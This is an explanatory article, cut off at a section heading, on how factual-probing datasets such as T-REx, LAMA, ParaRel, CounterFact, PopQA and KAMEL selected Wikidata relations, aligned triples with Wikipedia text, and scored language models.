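# How factual-probing benchmarks chose their Wikidata relations and entities

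## Facts as triples, and how the five datasets are related

A factual probe tests which facts a language model has learned. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words, and it picks up many facts about the world during training. To probe for one of them, a tester takes a recorded fact, such as Dante's birth in Florence, leaves out one part and checks whether the model fills it in correctly. Writing thousands of facts by hand would be slow, so builders of probes commonly take them from Wikidata, a free database edited by volunteers and hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, which also hosts Wikipedia.

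Five datasets made from Wikidata facts recur in this research: T-REx, zsRE, LAMA, CounterFact and PopQA. Their makers had different purposes. Researchers created T-REx and zsRE for systems that extract facts from text, and only later used them to study language models. The five are also not all independent, because CounterFact derives from LAMA, which derives from T-REx.

### Items, properties and triples

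Wikidata has a page for each thing it covers, such as a person, city, language or film. Editors call each of these an item, and each has a number that starts with Q. Andorra is Q228, for example, and the Catalan language is Q7026. The numbers are needed because different items can have the same name. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced PopQA, includes an example in which a search program looking for the singer-songwriter Michael Shelley returned a page about an applied mathematician with the same name. The two have different Wikidata numbers, but a question that contains only the name could be about either of them.

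Wikidata calls relations between items "properties" and gives them numbers too, which start with P. Place of birth is P19 and official language is P37. Editors discuss a proposed property before anyone creates it, and its page can include a description and a list of other names. The description can specify something the label doesn't. CityGraph, a New York University Abu Dhabi database, has an entry with the same number and label as Wikidata's P19. That entry, *place of birth (P19)*, defines the property as the most specific birth location known, preferring a city to a country and a hospital to a city. Under that definition, some people's recorded birthplace will be a hospital, though most readers would expect a town.

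A triple joins two items by a relation. For example, PopQA includes the triple (Geert Brusselers, place of birth, Eindhoven), which is (Q2148723, P19, Q9832) in Wikidata's identifiers. The first term is the subject, the entity the fact is about. The last is the object, the value the model must supply.

Triples have a direction. (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, capital, Paris) express the same fact but use different properties, P1376 and P36. In all the datasets discussed here, the model receives the subject and must produce the object, so the answers are France and Paris respectively. To test both directions, a builder has to include both properties.

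### From a triple to a score

Language models split text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary, and a token may be a whole word or part of one. The split varies between models and even between versions of one model. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), a later probe designed to remedy weaknesses in LAMA, gives the example of "Togo" in two versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The version that distinguishes capital letters splits the name into "To" and "go", while the version that ignores capitals keeps it whole. At any position in a text, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a tester can rank the tokens by probability.

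To use that ranking, the tester turns the triple into text with the object missing. This text can be a cloze prompt, which is a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". Masked models such as BERT can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, using the words on both sides of it. Causal models such as the GPT models predict each token from the ones before it, so the gap has to be at the end. The text can also be a question, as in zsRE and PopQA.

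These prompts are made from templates. A template is a sentence or question that a builder writes for a whole relation, with a slot where a program inserts each subject's name. PopQA's template for place of birth is "In what city was [subj] born?". For the triple above, this gives "In what city was Geert Brusselers born?". Any awkward wording in a template affects every prompt made from it.

Cloze prompts are usually scored by precision at one (P@1), which gives a fact 1 if the model ranks the recorded object first and 0 otherwise. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which introduced LAMA, defines a more general measure, P@k, which gives a fact 1 if the recorded object is among the model's top k answers. One of the paper's examples is the prompt "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", for which Wikidata has Florence. The larger version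 of BERT ranked Rome first and Florence second, by a margin too small to show in the rounded figures, so the fact scores 0 under P@1 but would score 1 under P@2.

Petroni and colleagues compute P@1 for each relation and then average over the relations, so a small relation counts as much as a large one. If a model gets 8 of 10 facts right for one relation and 200 of 1,000 for another, its average is 50%, even though it answered only about 21% of all the prompts correctly. Changing the list of relations can therefore affect the overall score out of proportion to the number of facts added or removed.

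Relations also differ in cardinality, that is, in how many subjects share an object and how many objects a subject has:

- One-to-one (1-1): a country has one capital, and a city is the capital of one country, as with France and Paris.
- Many-to-one (N-1): many people share Florence as their place of birth, but each of them has only one place of birth.
- Many-to-many (N-M): Greece shares a border with Albania and with Bulgaria, and each of those countries has other neighbours too.

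These groups describe the usual pattern of the facts, which Wikidata does not enforce. The property for capital, for instance, has a constraint that a territory should have a single value, but editors treat such constraints as hints and may record exceptions. Cardinality matters to a tester because a score such as P@1 compares the model's first answer with one recorded object. That is reasonable for a place of birth, but a model asked about a border can give a true answer that differs from the one being tested.

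### What the makers wanted from each dataset

Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) built *T-REx* to help train programs that turn text into triples or triples into text. The first task is called relation extraction. For example, a program reads a sentence about Andorra and outputs (Andorra, official language, Catalan). Such a program learns from triples paired with sentences that state them, and this pairing is called alignment. Existing collections were small or covered few relations, so they aligned Wikidata triples with the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. Their abstract also mentions question answering and filling knowledge bases as uses for such data, but they do not list testing what a language model remembers.

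The dataset zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, comes from a similar concern. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) wanted a system that could extract relations it had not seen in training, which is what "zero-shot" means here. They replaced each relation with a question. Given the sentence "Turing obtained his PhD from Princeton" and the question "Where did Turing study?", a reading program that picks out "Princeton" has in effect extracted a triple. A new relation then needs only a new question. They took their facts from WikiReading, a 2016 dataset in which Hewlett and colleagues had matched Wikidata relations to Wikipedia articles. The system was always given a sentence, and part of its task was to recognise when that sentence did not contain the answer.

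LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) tests whether a model can recall facts without being given the text that states them. Petroni and colleagues asked how much relational knowledge a model holds after its ordinary training, and whether a model was comparable to a knowledge base that an extraction system had built from text. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it completed a cloze prompt correctly. LAMA has four parts, drawn from T-REx, from a smaller set of Wikipedia facts called Google-RE, from the common-sense database ConceptNet and from SQuAD, a collection of questions on Wikipedia passages. According to Wiland and colleagues, later research has mainly used the T-REx part. That part connects LAMA to Wikidata and to CounterFact.

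A sixth dataset, ParaRel, comes between LAMA and CounterFact. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* to test whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. A consistent model completes "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" with the same television network, whether or not that network is correct. Elazar and colleagues started from LAMA's relations and templates, added paraphrases, and filled them with facts from T-REx.

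CounterFact serves another purpose, which is to test model editors. These are methods that change a trained model so that it gives a new answer for one fact and leaves other facts alone. For example, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, edited a model to place the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine. Medicine is the counterfactual target, the false object that the model is supposed to adopt. They chose false facts because a model is unlikely to favour such answers before the edit. A good edit should hold when the prompt is reworded, and it should not make the model place other physicists in medicine as well. To check for this kind of spillover, CounterFact includes neighbourhood subjects, which truly have the same relation and object as the edited subject had before the edit. The Louvre, for example, would be a neighbourhood subject for an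 edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, because both are in Paris.

Editing research had already adopted zsRE by then. Meng and colleagues trace this use to De Cao and colleagues, whose version Mitchell and colleagues extended. In an editing test, a zsRE record consists of a statement to insert, a rewording of it and an unrelated fact that should not change. The questions originally tested whether a program could find an answer in a passage. Editing tests leave out the passage and use the questions to check whether an edit has put the answer into the model. Meng and colleagues considered the zsRE test a reasonable starting point but too coarse to tell a real change in a fact from a superficial change in wording. They built CounterFact to make that distinction.

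*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA to study when a user can rely on what a model has memorised and when the system should use retrieval, which means fetching a passage of text and placing it before the question. The paper tests the idea that models memorise facts about much-discussed subjects and miss the rest. Existing question sets leaned heavily towards famous subjects, so PopQA's questions range from the famous to the obscure, with fame measured by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The triples come straight from Wikidata, and a Wikipedia sentence doesn't have to state them.

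### Shared descent

| Dataset | Made for | Source of its facts |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx (2018) | Training relation extraction and text generation | Wikidata triples aligned with Wikipedia summaries |
| LAMA (2019) | Probing language models | T-REx, for the part discussed here |
| ParaRel (2021) | Testing consistency across wordings | LAMA's relations and templates, with T-REx facts |
| CounterFact (2022) | Testing model edits | ParaRel, with neighbourhood subjects from Wikidata |
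| zsRE (2017) | Relation extraction through questions | WikiReading, which aligns Wikidata with Wikipedia articles |
| PopQA (2022) | Studying popularity and retrieval | Wikidata directly |

The datasets in the first four rows form a single line of descent, which limits what agreement between them can prove. Every relation in ParaRel comes from LAMA's list, and every CounterFact record starts from a ParaRel entry. If T-REx holds few facts of some kind, or holds them with errors, the same gap or error can pass into LAMA, ParaRel and CounterFact. If a researcher finds on all three that models handle one relation much better than another, the result is closer to one finding on one stock of facts, measured in three ways, than to three separate confirmations. The repetition still has some value, because the three differ in wording and scoring, and their makers tried them on different models. A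 pattern that appears in all of them is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one template or one model, though it could easily be an accident of the facts they share.

A result that also holds on zsRE or PopQA is better supported, because their facts were taken from Wikidata in other ways. The datasets are still only partly independent, since an error in Wikidata can affect all of them, and zsRE, like T-REx, depends on what Wikipedia articles contain.

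The builder of a factual-probing dataset first decides whether to draw facts from all of Wikidata or only from the triples that some text appears to state. The builder then chooses which relations to keep, and after that what counts as an answer, including whether it must be a single token and whether a question may have several correct answers. The next steps are wording the templates and sampling the subjects. An editing test also needs a false answer for each fact, paraphrases, and neighbouring subjects. The order matters because each decision applies only to the facts left by the earlier ones. A fact dropped early stays out unless the builder goes back to Wikidata, as Meng and colleagues did for their neighbourhood subjects.

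## Starting from facts that Wikipedia text already states

T-REx, zsRE and the Google-RE part of LAMA start from triples that someone has matched to Wikipedia text. The matching comes before any choice of relations, so the test cannot include a fact that no text seems to state. ParaRel and CounterFact inherit this restriction from T-REx.

Matching millions of triples to sentences has to be automated, and the usual method is distant supervision. A program takes a known triple, looks for a sentence that names both its subject and its object, and treats that sentence as stating the triple. Given (Dante, place of birth, Florence), it would accept "Dante was born in Florence". It would also accept "Florence exiled Dante in 1302", which doesn't say where he was born, and it would miss "He was born in Florence", which doesn't name him. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle these two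 kinds of error.

### The T-REx pipeline

The pipeline in *T-REx* has two inputs. One is a set of 4.6 million English texts, each the opening summary (or "abstract") of a Wikipedia article. The other is a copy of Wikidata from May 2017 with 144 million triples. Five steps prepare the texts:

1. A document reader splits each text into sentences and words and notes where each one starts and ends.
2. An entity linker called DBpedia Spotlight finds names and attaches an identifier to each, so that "Florence" becomes the Italian city and not a woman with that name.
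3. A Stanford program, SUTime, finds dates and rewrites them in the standard format that databases use.
4. A predicate linker looks for words that match a relation's Wikidata label or one of its listed alternatives, such as "bordered by" for *shares border with*.
5. A coreference step works out what the pronouns refer to. Besides a standard Stanford tool, it uses a simple rule: Wikidata's entries for gender and type determine which pronouns could stand for the article's topic, and the program then links those pronouns to it.

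Three programs, called aligners, then match triples to the prepared sentences. AllEnt takes every pair of entities in a sentence, including those behind pronouns, and keeps any Wikidata triple that joins them. SPO (subject, predicate, object) also requires the sentence to contain words for the relation. NoSub works on the assumption that every sentence in an abstract is about the article's topic, so it needs to find only the other entity.

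The paper illustrates the difference with a two-sentence biography of David Bowie that gives his professions, his birthplace in Brixton, London, and his parents' names. NoSub finds the facts about Bowie but misses that Brixton is in London, because Bowie is neither the subject nor the object of that fact. AllEnt finds it, but also picks up two sample triples that the text doesn't support, a divorce between the parents and the mother's death in London, because the names share a sentence. SPO avoids both errors because the text has no words for divorce or death. It keeps Bowie's work as an actor, which the text introduces with "worked as", but loses his work as a singer, which has no such phrase.

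| Aligner | What it must find in the sentence | Abstracts | Alignments | Relations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllEnt | Both entities, by name or pronoun | 3.09 million | 11.1 million | 633 | 88% |
| NoSub | One entity, with the article's topic as the other | 2.85 million | 5.2 million | 642 | 97.8% |
| SPO | Both entities and words for the relation | 0.79 million | 1.2 million | 336 | 95.7% |

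Descriptions of T-REx usually combine the size of the AllEnt aligner's output (11 million triples matched to 3.09 million abstracts, or 6.2 million sentences) with the accuracy of the NoSub aligner's (97.8%). Petroni and colleagues warn that the alignment behind LAMA can be noisy, then cite the 97.8% without naming the aligner. If they also used AllEnt's matches, that figure is too high for part of their data. At 88% accuracy, about 1.3 million of AllEnt's 11.1 million alignments would be wrong, compared with a little over 100,000 of NoSub's. T-REx labels each triple with the aligner that produced it, so a benchmark builder could keep only NoSub's, but Petroni and colleagues do not report doing so.

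A wrong alignment pairs a triple with a sentence that does not state it, but this does not make the triple false. In the paper's own example of an error, the program attaches (Ireland, capital, Dublin) to a sentence about Jonathan Swift's birth in "Dublin, Ireland". Wikidata still contains that triple, so LAMA still scores a model's answer against Wikidata's value.

### How the accuracy was measured

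The accuracy figures come from a crowdsourced check of 2,600 alignments from 700 abstracts. At least five people judged each alignment and were instructed to accept it only if the abstract explicitly mentioned the triple. A quarter of the questions were tests with known answers, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 80% on them.

AllEnt's accuracy varied widely by relation, from 100% on dates of birth to 75% on spouses, 40% on capitals and 14% on shared borders. A sentence describing Andorra as "bordered by Spain and France" suggests why borders did so badly. It names three countries, and AllEnt would match it to (Spain, shares border with, France) as well as to the two facts it states. SPO scored 100% on both capitals and borders, and the paper gives no NoSub figure for either. These per-relation figures probably rest on few cases, since the 2,600 judgements covered all three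 aligners and every relation. The judges disagreed most about borders, where on average almost a third of them voted against the majority.

The alignments are also spread unevenly across relations, and many relations have few examples. T-REx still has more examples than two earlier collections, NYT-FB and TAC-KBP, for both common and rare relations. In NYT-FB, which pairs *New York Times* text with another database, a single relation about countries made up 30.7% of the alignments. Because several sentences can match the same triple, the 11.1 million alignments in T-REx cover at most 8% of the 144 million input triples.

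### One triple that survives and one that cannot

The project's website, *A Large Scale Alignment of Natural Language with Knowledge Base Triples* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018), has a sample record for (Andorra, official language, Catalan). Andorra's abstract includes "The official language is Catalan". That sentence doesn't name Andorra, but NoSub keeps the triple because it assumes the country is the subject and needs to find only "Catalan".

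The sample record instead places the triple in the first sentence of the abstract, where "Catalan" labels the local form of the country's name. Judges in the accuracy check were asked whether the abstract mentions the fact, so they could correctly accept this alignment. But a researcher who used the record to find the sentence that states the fact would get the wrong one. So even NoSub's 97.8% is better evidence about whole abstracts than about single sentences.

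The triple (Angeles blancos, original language of work, Spanish), from the dataset behind zsRE, cannot be matched to the text of its subject's own article. The article describes *Angeles blancos* as a Mexican telenovela made for the broadcaster Televisa in 1990 but never names the language, and NoSub and AllEnt would both need "Spanish" in the text. The triple could still be matched to another article whose abstract named both the programme and the language, but such an abstract seems unlikely. Most readers would work out the language from "Mexican telenovela", and a language model might too. LAMA does test the original language of films and programmes, but only for works whose triples passed the matching.

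### WikiReading and Google-RE

The facts in zsRE come from *WikiReading* (Hewlett, Lacoste and colleagues, 2016), which matched facts to text much more loosely. It took Wikidata items that had a Wikipedia article and paired each item's facts with the whole article, without checking that the article stated them, because the task was to predict the answer by any means, including inference. The answer appears word for word in the article in only 45.6% of entries. The dataset has more than 18 million entries from 4.7 million articles. It covers 867 properties, but the 20 most common account for 75% of the entries and the 180 most common for 99%.

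Levy and colleagues needed a specific sentence for each fact, so they applied distant supervision to WikiReading. For each triple, they took the first sentence in the subject's article that contained both the subject and the answer. When a sentence contained several answers for the same relation, they merged them into one set, such as "businessman", "inventor" and "industrial designer" for Steve Jobs's occupation. More than half of WikiReading's entries lack the exact answer in the article, so requiring a sentence that contains it must have removed a large share of them.

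Taking the first match can also pick the wrong sentence. If an article mentions a singer's concert in Vienna before it mentions her birth there, the concert sentence becomes the evidence for her birthplace. Levy and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, but they give noisy distant supervision as one reason why 58 of their 178 candidate relations had no usable question. They also examined 50 of their system's apparent mistakes on new subjects and attributed 36% to faulty annotation, mostly entries missing from Wikidata.

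Google-RE instead relied on people to check facts against Wikipedia text. Its facts use identifiers from Freebase, a database Google ran at the time, so they don't come from Wikidata. *50,000 Lessons on How to Read* (Orr, 2013) announced the first release, with nearly 10,000 examples of place of birth and over 40,000 of attending or graduating from an institution. Each example came with a Wikipedia passage, and at least five raters judged whether the passage supported the triple. *New data release* (Gabrilovich, 2014) announced another 2,490 dates of birth, 3,042 places of death and 1,850 educational degrees, bringing the total to nearly 60,000. LAMA uses three of the five relations and leaves out the other two because most of their answers are too long for its scoring.

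Petroni and colleagues describe these facts as manually extracted from Wikipedia. "Manually judged" would be more accurate, because the raters assessed candidate triples, and the first release deliberately included some they had rejected. The accepted triples are still better attested than any that a program matched without human review.

The methods can give different results on the same passage. One passage from the first release introduces Morris Smith Miller as a congressman from New York, and the next sentence begins "Born in New York City, he graduated from Union College". All five raters accepted New York City as his birthplace. The rule used for zsRE would find no match, because neither sentence contains both Miller's name and the city. NoSub would match the second sentence because Miller is the topic of the article, and AllEnt would match it too if it linked "he" to Miller.

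### What matching adds and what it removes

Matching a triple to a Wikipedia passage gives some evidence that a model's training text contained the fact. BERT was trained partly on English Wikipedia, so its training text probably included the passage. The evidence is weaker for models trained on other text, such as the original version of ELMo, an earlier language model that Petroni and colleagues also tested and that was not trained on Wikipedia.

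A model may also have been exposed to a fact without understanding it. Petroni and colleagues point out that BERT may have learned only that certain subjects and objects tend to occur together. Matching facts to sentences makes this harder to rule out, because a program that looks for two names in one sentence selects facts that a model could learn this way.

The second benefit is a fairer comparison with relation extraction. An extraction program can only find facts in the text it receives, so Petroni and colleagues gave their program the sentences matched to the test facts. On the T-REx part of LAMA, the larger version of BERT scored 32.3%. The extraction program scored 6.1% when it had to match names exactly, and 33.8% with an artificial aid that credited it for finding the right kind of relation even if it got the names wrong.

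When a fact is matched to a sentence that does not state it, the extraction program cannot extract it, but BERT can still answer from its training. The program's 33.8%, only 1.5 points above BERT's score, may therefore understate how well it would do with correctly matched sentences.

Matching tends to remove facts that are spread over several sentences or only implied, although NoSub and the coreference step recover some of the former. An example of an implied fact is a person's sex or gender. This is the second most common property in WikiReading, with over a million training entries, but a biography usually conveys it through "he" or "she" rather than "male" or "female". A test built on word matches will contain few such facts, even though a model has plenty of text to learn them from.

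This approach is most likely to miss facts about subjects with little written about them. A subject without an English Wikipedia article has no abstract for T-REx to search, so its facts can enter only through articles about something else. WikiReading drops such subjects altogether. It covers 4.7 million articles, while Wikidata had about 16 million items at the time. Even among subjects with articles, AllEnt found at least one triple in only 3.09 million of the 4.6 million abstracts, which leaves about a third with none. The paper doesn't explain why, but a very short abstract contains few names to match.

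*When Not to Trust Language Models* accounted for how often a subject's name appears in web text when sampling facts for PopQA, but did not require any text to connect the subject with the object. This let in facts about obscure people and works that T-REx's aligners might never have matched to text.

This makes a wrong answer harder to interpret. If a model cannot name Geert Brusselers's birthplace, it may have failed to retain the fact, or its training text may never have included it. PopQA uses page views instead of counting mentions in the training text, partly because counting takes a lot of computation and partly because GPT-3's training text is not public. The cause of a failure matters little for deciding when to use retrieval, but a study of how well models retain facts from their training text would need to establish that the text included those facts.

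## Choosing which relations to keep

The matching step leaves far more relations than a probe can conveniently use. The three T-REx aligners each found between 336 and 642 relations, while LAMA uses 41. A short list is more practical because someone has to write a template for every relation and check that it works with different subjects. zsRE's list fell from 178 relations to 120 for lack of usable questions.

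The list of relations also determines what kinds of fact the probe can test, and adding more facts for the same relations doesn't change that. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) tested BERT on almost 4 million triples sampled from Wikidata. That is more than a hundred times as many as in the T-REx part of LAMA, but they cover the same 41 relations.

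### LAMA's 41 relations

For LAMA, Petroni and colleagues used 41 Wikidata relations from T-REx, with at most 1,000 facts for each. They wanted more facts and a broader set of relations than Google-RE offered, but they don't explain why they chose these 41. Later descriptions of LAMA, such as the one by Veseli and colleagues, give the number without explaining the choice.

The single-token rule that excluded two Google-RE relations probably also shaped the T-REx list, since it would have been a reason to drop any relation whose answers are people's full names. The list also includes two pairs of opposite relations, *capital* with *capital of* and *part of* with *consists of*, to test facts in both directions.

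Veseli and colleagues name all 41 relations. Grouped by the kind of subject each one usually has, they are:

- People (15): place of birth, place of death, citizenship, native language, languages spoken, profession, field of work, employer, work location, position held, religion, playing position in a sport, instrument, musical genre, record label.
- Places (10): country, location, administrative territory, continent, capital, capital of, official language, shared borders, twin towns, diplomatic relations.
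- Creative works (4): original language of a film or programme, language of a written work, country of origin, original broadcaster.
- Organisations (3): headquarters, place of foundation, owner.
- Other or mixed (9): developer, manufacturer, country of jurisdiction, membership, named after, part of, consists of, instance of, subclass of.

Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, *location* also covers events, and Petroni and colleagues illustrate it with the London Jazz Festival.

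Their table of example answers also includes two relations missing from the list above, membership of a sports team (P54) and membership of a political party (P102). Since the count is 41 relations in both papers, the most likely explanation is that the examples came from a slightly different version of the data.

### How the later sets changed the list

ParaRel kept 38 of the 41 relations. Elazar and colleagues left out three because they were "poorly defined, or consist of mixed and heterogeneous entities", but their footnote does not name them. The three may be *part of*, *consists of* and *instance of*, since almost anything can be their subject, but this is only a guess. ParaRel also narrowed some of the relations it kept. Most of the *genre* facts were about music, so it removed answers such as "satire", "sitcom" and "thriller", which would not fit its templates.

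CounterFact appears to use 34 relations. Meng and colleagues report 21,919 records in total and an average of 645 per relation, which gives 33.98 relations. Their figures for counterfactual statements and paraphrases also give about 34. That is four fewer than ParaRel has, yet they describe no step that removes relations when building the records. One of their example templates is for the sport a person plays professionally, which is not among the 41 relations that Veseli and colleagues name. CounterFact may therefore follow LAMA's relations less closely than the papers suggest.

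PopQA's makers started again from Wikidata. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* they describe their 16 relations as "diverse" and give no other reason for choosing them. They do explain why they wanted a fixed list at all. Existing question sets worded their questions in so many ways that it was hard to tell which relation a question was about, and they wanted to compare relations with one another. The 16 are:

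- People (6): occupation, place of birth, father, mother, religion, sport.
- Places (3): country, capital, capital of.
- Creative works (6): genre, producer, director, screenwriter, composer, author.
- Other (1): colour.

The table below compares the four sets. ParaRel's shares are ranges because they depend on which three relations it dropped. CounterFact's totals do not allow a similar count.

| Set | Relations | Stated reason for the choice | People | Places | Creative works | Organisations | Other or mixed |
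|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, T-REx part | 41 | None for these 41 | 37% | 24% | 10% | 7% | 22% |
| ParaRel | 38 | LAMA's list minus three poorly defined or mixed relations | 32–39% | 18–26% | 3–11% | 0–8% | 16–24% |
| CounterFact | About 34 | None beyond starting from ParaRel | – | – | – | – | – |
| PopQA | 16 | "Diverse" | 38% | 19% | 38% | 0% | 6% |

Seven of PopQA's relations also appear in LAMA: place of birth, occupation, religion, genre, country, capital and capital of. The real overlap is slightly smaller, because *genre* in LAMA mostly means the kind of music a musician plays, while in PopQA it means the genre of a work, such as the fantasy magazine *Unknown*. PopQA's *producer* relation is about film producers, so it does not match LAMA's similar-sounding relation about manufacturers, as in "iPod Touch is produced by Apple".

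PopQA mainly adds relations whose answers are people. For seven of its 16 relations, the answer is a parent or someone who helped to make a work. No LAMA relation regularly has a person as its answer, although *named after* and *owner* occasionally could.

### How the list affects the score

LAMA's overall score is an average over relations, so a few easy ones can raise it noticeably. Petroni and colleagues classify two relations, including *capital of*, as one-to-one. These two contain 937 of the 34,039 facts, or less than 3%, and the larger version of BERT scored 74.5% on them. Without them, its overall score would fall from 32.3% to about 30.1%.

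The mix of subjects also affects the score. Veseli and colleagues sorted BERT's answers from most to least confident and measured what share of the facts BERT could answer before its precision fell below 90%. On LAMA's facts, that share was 86% for manufacturers and 81% for *capital of*, but zero for 14 of the 41 relations. It averaged 20% for the ten relations about places and 7% for the fifteen about people. Almost all of the 7% came from native language and languages spoken, and none of the other thirteen scored above 2%. This test is much stricter than P@1, so a zero does not mean that BERT got every answer wrong. But the results suggest that a probe with more relations about people would have made BERT look less knowledgeable.

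Accuracy on PopQA also varied by relation, and *When Not to Trust Language Models* offers a partial explanation. Some relations, such as colour, have few possible answers, so a model can do fairly well by always giving a common one, such as "red". For others, including nationality, a model can sometimes guess the answer from the subject's name. Models tended to be more accurate on *country* and *sport* than on *occupation*, *author* and *director*, and their accuracy on *country* and *sport* depended less on the subject's fame. The paper takes this weak link with fame as a sign that models were partly guessing. If so, adding relations like *country* to a probe raises the score without showing that the model remembers more.

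### Place of birth compared with employer

Place of birth appears in LAMA, ParaRel and PopQA, and probably in CounterFact as well:

- In the Google-RE part of LAMA, the template is "[S] was born in [O]", with 2,937 facts out of the nearly 10,000 examples that Google released.
- In the T-REx part, the prompts have the same form, with at most 1,000 facts.
- ParaRel adds paraphrases and lets the model choose only among recorded birthplaces, such as Paris, London and Tokyo.
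- CounterFact includes the false statement "Garth Knox is native to Frankfurt". Meng and colleagues do not label its relation, but after they made this edit with their own method, the model wrote that Knox was born in Frankfurt am Main.
- PopQA asks "In what city was [subj] born?", with at most 2,000 questions for the relation.

The place-of-birth relation meets nearly every rule the builders applied. Wikidata records a birthplace for a great many people, and Wikipedia biographies often mention it near the start, where an aligner can find it. A person has only one birthplace, and it never changes. The answer is often a city with a short, familiar name, and one sentence template works for almost everybody.

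Even so, the relation is not easy for models. On the Google-RE birthplace facts, BERT-large scored 16.1%, compared with 4.6% for always giving the most common birthplace.

It is still somewhat unclear how precise the answer should be. Elazar and colleagues count two different cities as a contradiction, but not a city and its country. PopQA's question specifies a city, but only the answer recorded in Wikidata counts as correct. If Wikidata gives a hospital or a village, a model that correctly names the nearest city would still be marked wrong.

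An employer is harder to ask about because people change jobs. Suppose a physicist worked at one university from 1990 to 1998 and has worked at another since then. Wikidata can record both jobs, with their start and end dates attached as qualifiers. A triple has no place for qualifiers, so both jobs become undated statements that the physicist works for a university. The prompt "[X] works for ___" then has two recorded answers, only one of which is true today.

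LAMA and ParaRel kept *employer* anyway, without dates. The sports-team relation in LAMA's examples has the same problem. The recorded answer to "Dani Alves plays with ___" is Barcelona, but Alves played for several clubs, and the prompt doesn't specify a season.

### Kinds of fact that are missing

None of the four lists includes relations whose answers are quantities, such as a city's population or a building's height. Meng and colleagues require every object in CounterFact to be a Wikidata item, which rules out numbers and dates. The nearest exception is the 1,825 dates of birth in the Google-RE part of LAMA. The larger version of BERT scored 1.4% on these, slightly below the 1.9% it would have got by always giving the most common answer.

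Events with several participants are missing because of the triple format. The sale of Alaska had a seller, a buyer, a date and a price. A triple can link the sale to any one of them, but a question built from that triple cannot test whether the model can put all four together. Procedures such as recipes and legal processes have a similar problem because they are series of steps in a particular order. Dated statements are missing for the same reason that *employer* is awkward.

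A triple can express a cause. The ConceptNet part of LAMA includes prompts such as "Sometimes virus causes ___", where the expected answer is "infection". But these are common-sense statements about types of things, and none of the Wikidata lists includes a relation for the cause of a particular war or accident.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, noting that they studied factual associations and did not look at logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

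### A longer list in KAMEL

Kalo and Fichtel (2022) built *KAMEL* to cover more of Wikidata. They still wanted facts that appear in Wikipedia, but they searched whole articles instead of opening summaries. They used a newer alignment tool with an extra step to remove bad matches. This gave them almost 9.9 million distinct triples and 1,493 relations. By their count, T-REx has 371 relations, but its makers report 633 for the AllEnt aligner alone. Kalo and Fichtel do not explain the difference.

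They then went through the relations by hand and removed four types:

1. Relations with values that were not single whole numbers, such as measurements that make no sense without a unit. They kept dates but reduced them to years.
2. Relations about Wikidata itself.
3. Relations that are hard to interpret without qualifiers.
4. Relations that are too general to make a useful question.

That left 234 relations. For each one, they sampled 1,400 queries and put 200 of them in the test set. A relation with fewer than 1,400 usable queries could not have met that quota, so the list probably leaves out rare relations as well as unsuitable ones.

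KAMEL includes all but one of LAMA's 41 relations and adds almost 200 new ones. Kalo and Fichtel tested five causal models with roughly 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on both benchmarks. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the recorded answers that it gives. The best score was 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL. Scores on individual KAMEL relations ranged from zero to 93%.

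The longer list is only one possible cause of this drop. KAMEL also includes answers of any length, many questions that require several answers, numerical answers, and many little-known subjects. Comparing scores on only the 40 relations it shares with LAMA would help separate these effects. If those scores also fell to around 18%, the new relations would not be the main reason for the drop.

### Stricter lists since KAMEL

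Wiland and colleagues started from KAMEL's 234 relations when they built BEAR and kept only 78. Two of them reviewed the list independently and then discussed every case on which they disagreed. They removed relations for four main reasons:

- Some had too few objects with enough facts each to make a balanced set of answers.
- Some change over time, such as a person's residence. Undated questions about them would favour models trained on text from the same period as the test data.
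- Some have incomplete entries in Wikidata, so that a correct answer might count as an error. The entry for what an object is made of, for example, often lists only the main materials.
- Some cover too many kinds of thing. Wikidata's *country* relation applies to events, ships, websites and codes of standards, among others.

The last reason would also be an objection to LAMA and PopQA, which both use *country*. PopQA's question "In what country is [subj]?" works well for a town but not for a ship. Each of BEAR's reasons makes the scoring fairer, but together they favour facts with a single, permanent and fully recorded value, like place of birth, and leave out much of what people look up because it changes.

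Li (2026) chose the relations for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* by a different principle, because the aim was to estimate the size of commercial models whose makers do not publish it. Storing facts takes up parameters, so the number of facts a model knows should indicate its size, but only if the model has to store each answer. Li therefore looked for facts that a model cannot calculate, or infer from other facts or from patterns in language. LAMA's prompt "Hamburg Airport is named after ___" would fail this test because the answer is in the question.

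Of Li's 1,400 questions, 557 come from Wikidata. They mostly ask when institutions such as universities, museums and journals were founded, or for attributes like a country's capital. Founding years fit the rule well because even a model that can narrow the date to a period of about 500 years still needs about nine yes-or-no choices to find the exact year. Capitals fit less well. Li concedes that a model could guess some of them because European capitals tend to be large cities.

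Across 93 models of known size, scores on these questions rose closely in line with the number of parameters. One of Li's filters may have made that relationship look stronger than it is. It removed a question whenever a more capable reference model got it wrong and a less capable one got it right. The filter was meant to catch ambiguous questions, but it also removes some cases where a larger model knows less than a smaller one.

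## Requiring the answer to be a single token

Petroni and colleagues kept a fact for LAMA only if its object was a single token. Under BERT's case-sensitive tokenizer, this rule allows Florence as a birthplace but excludes Buenos Aires. The rule can therefore remove most of a relation's facts even when the relation stays in the benchmark.

### Why LAMA allows only one token

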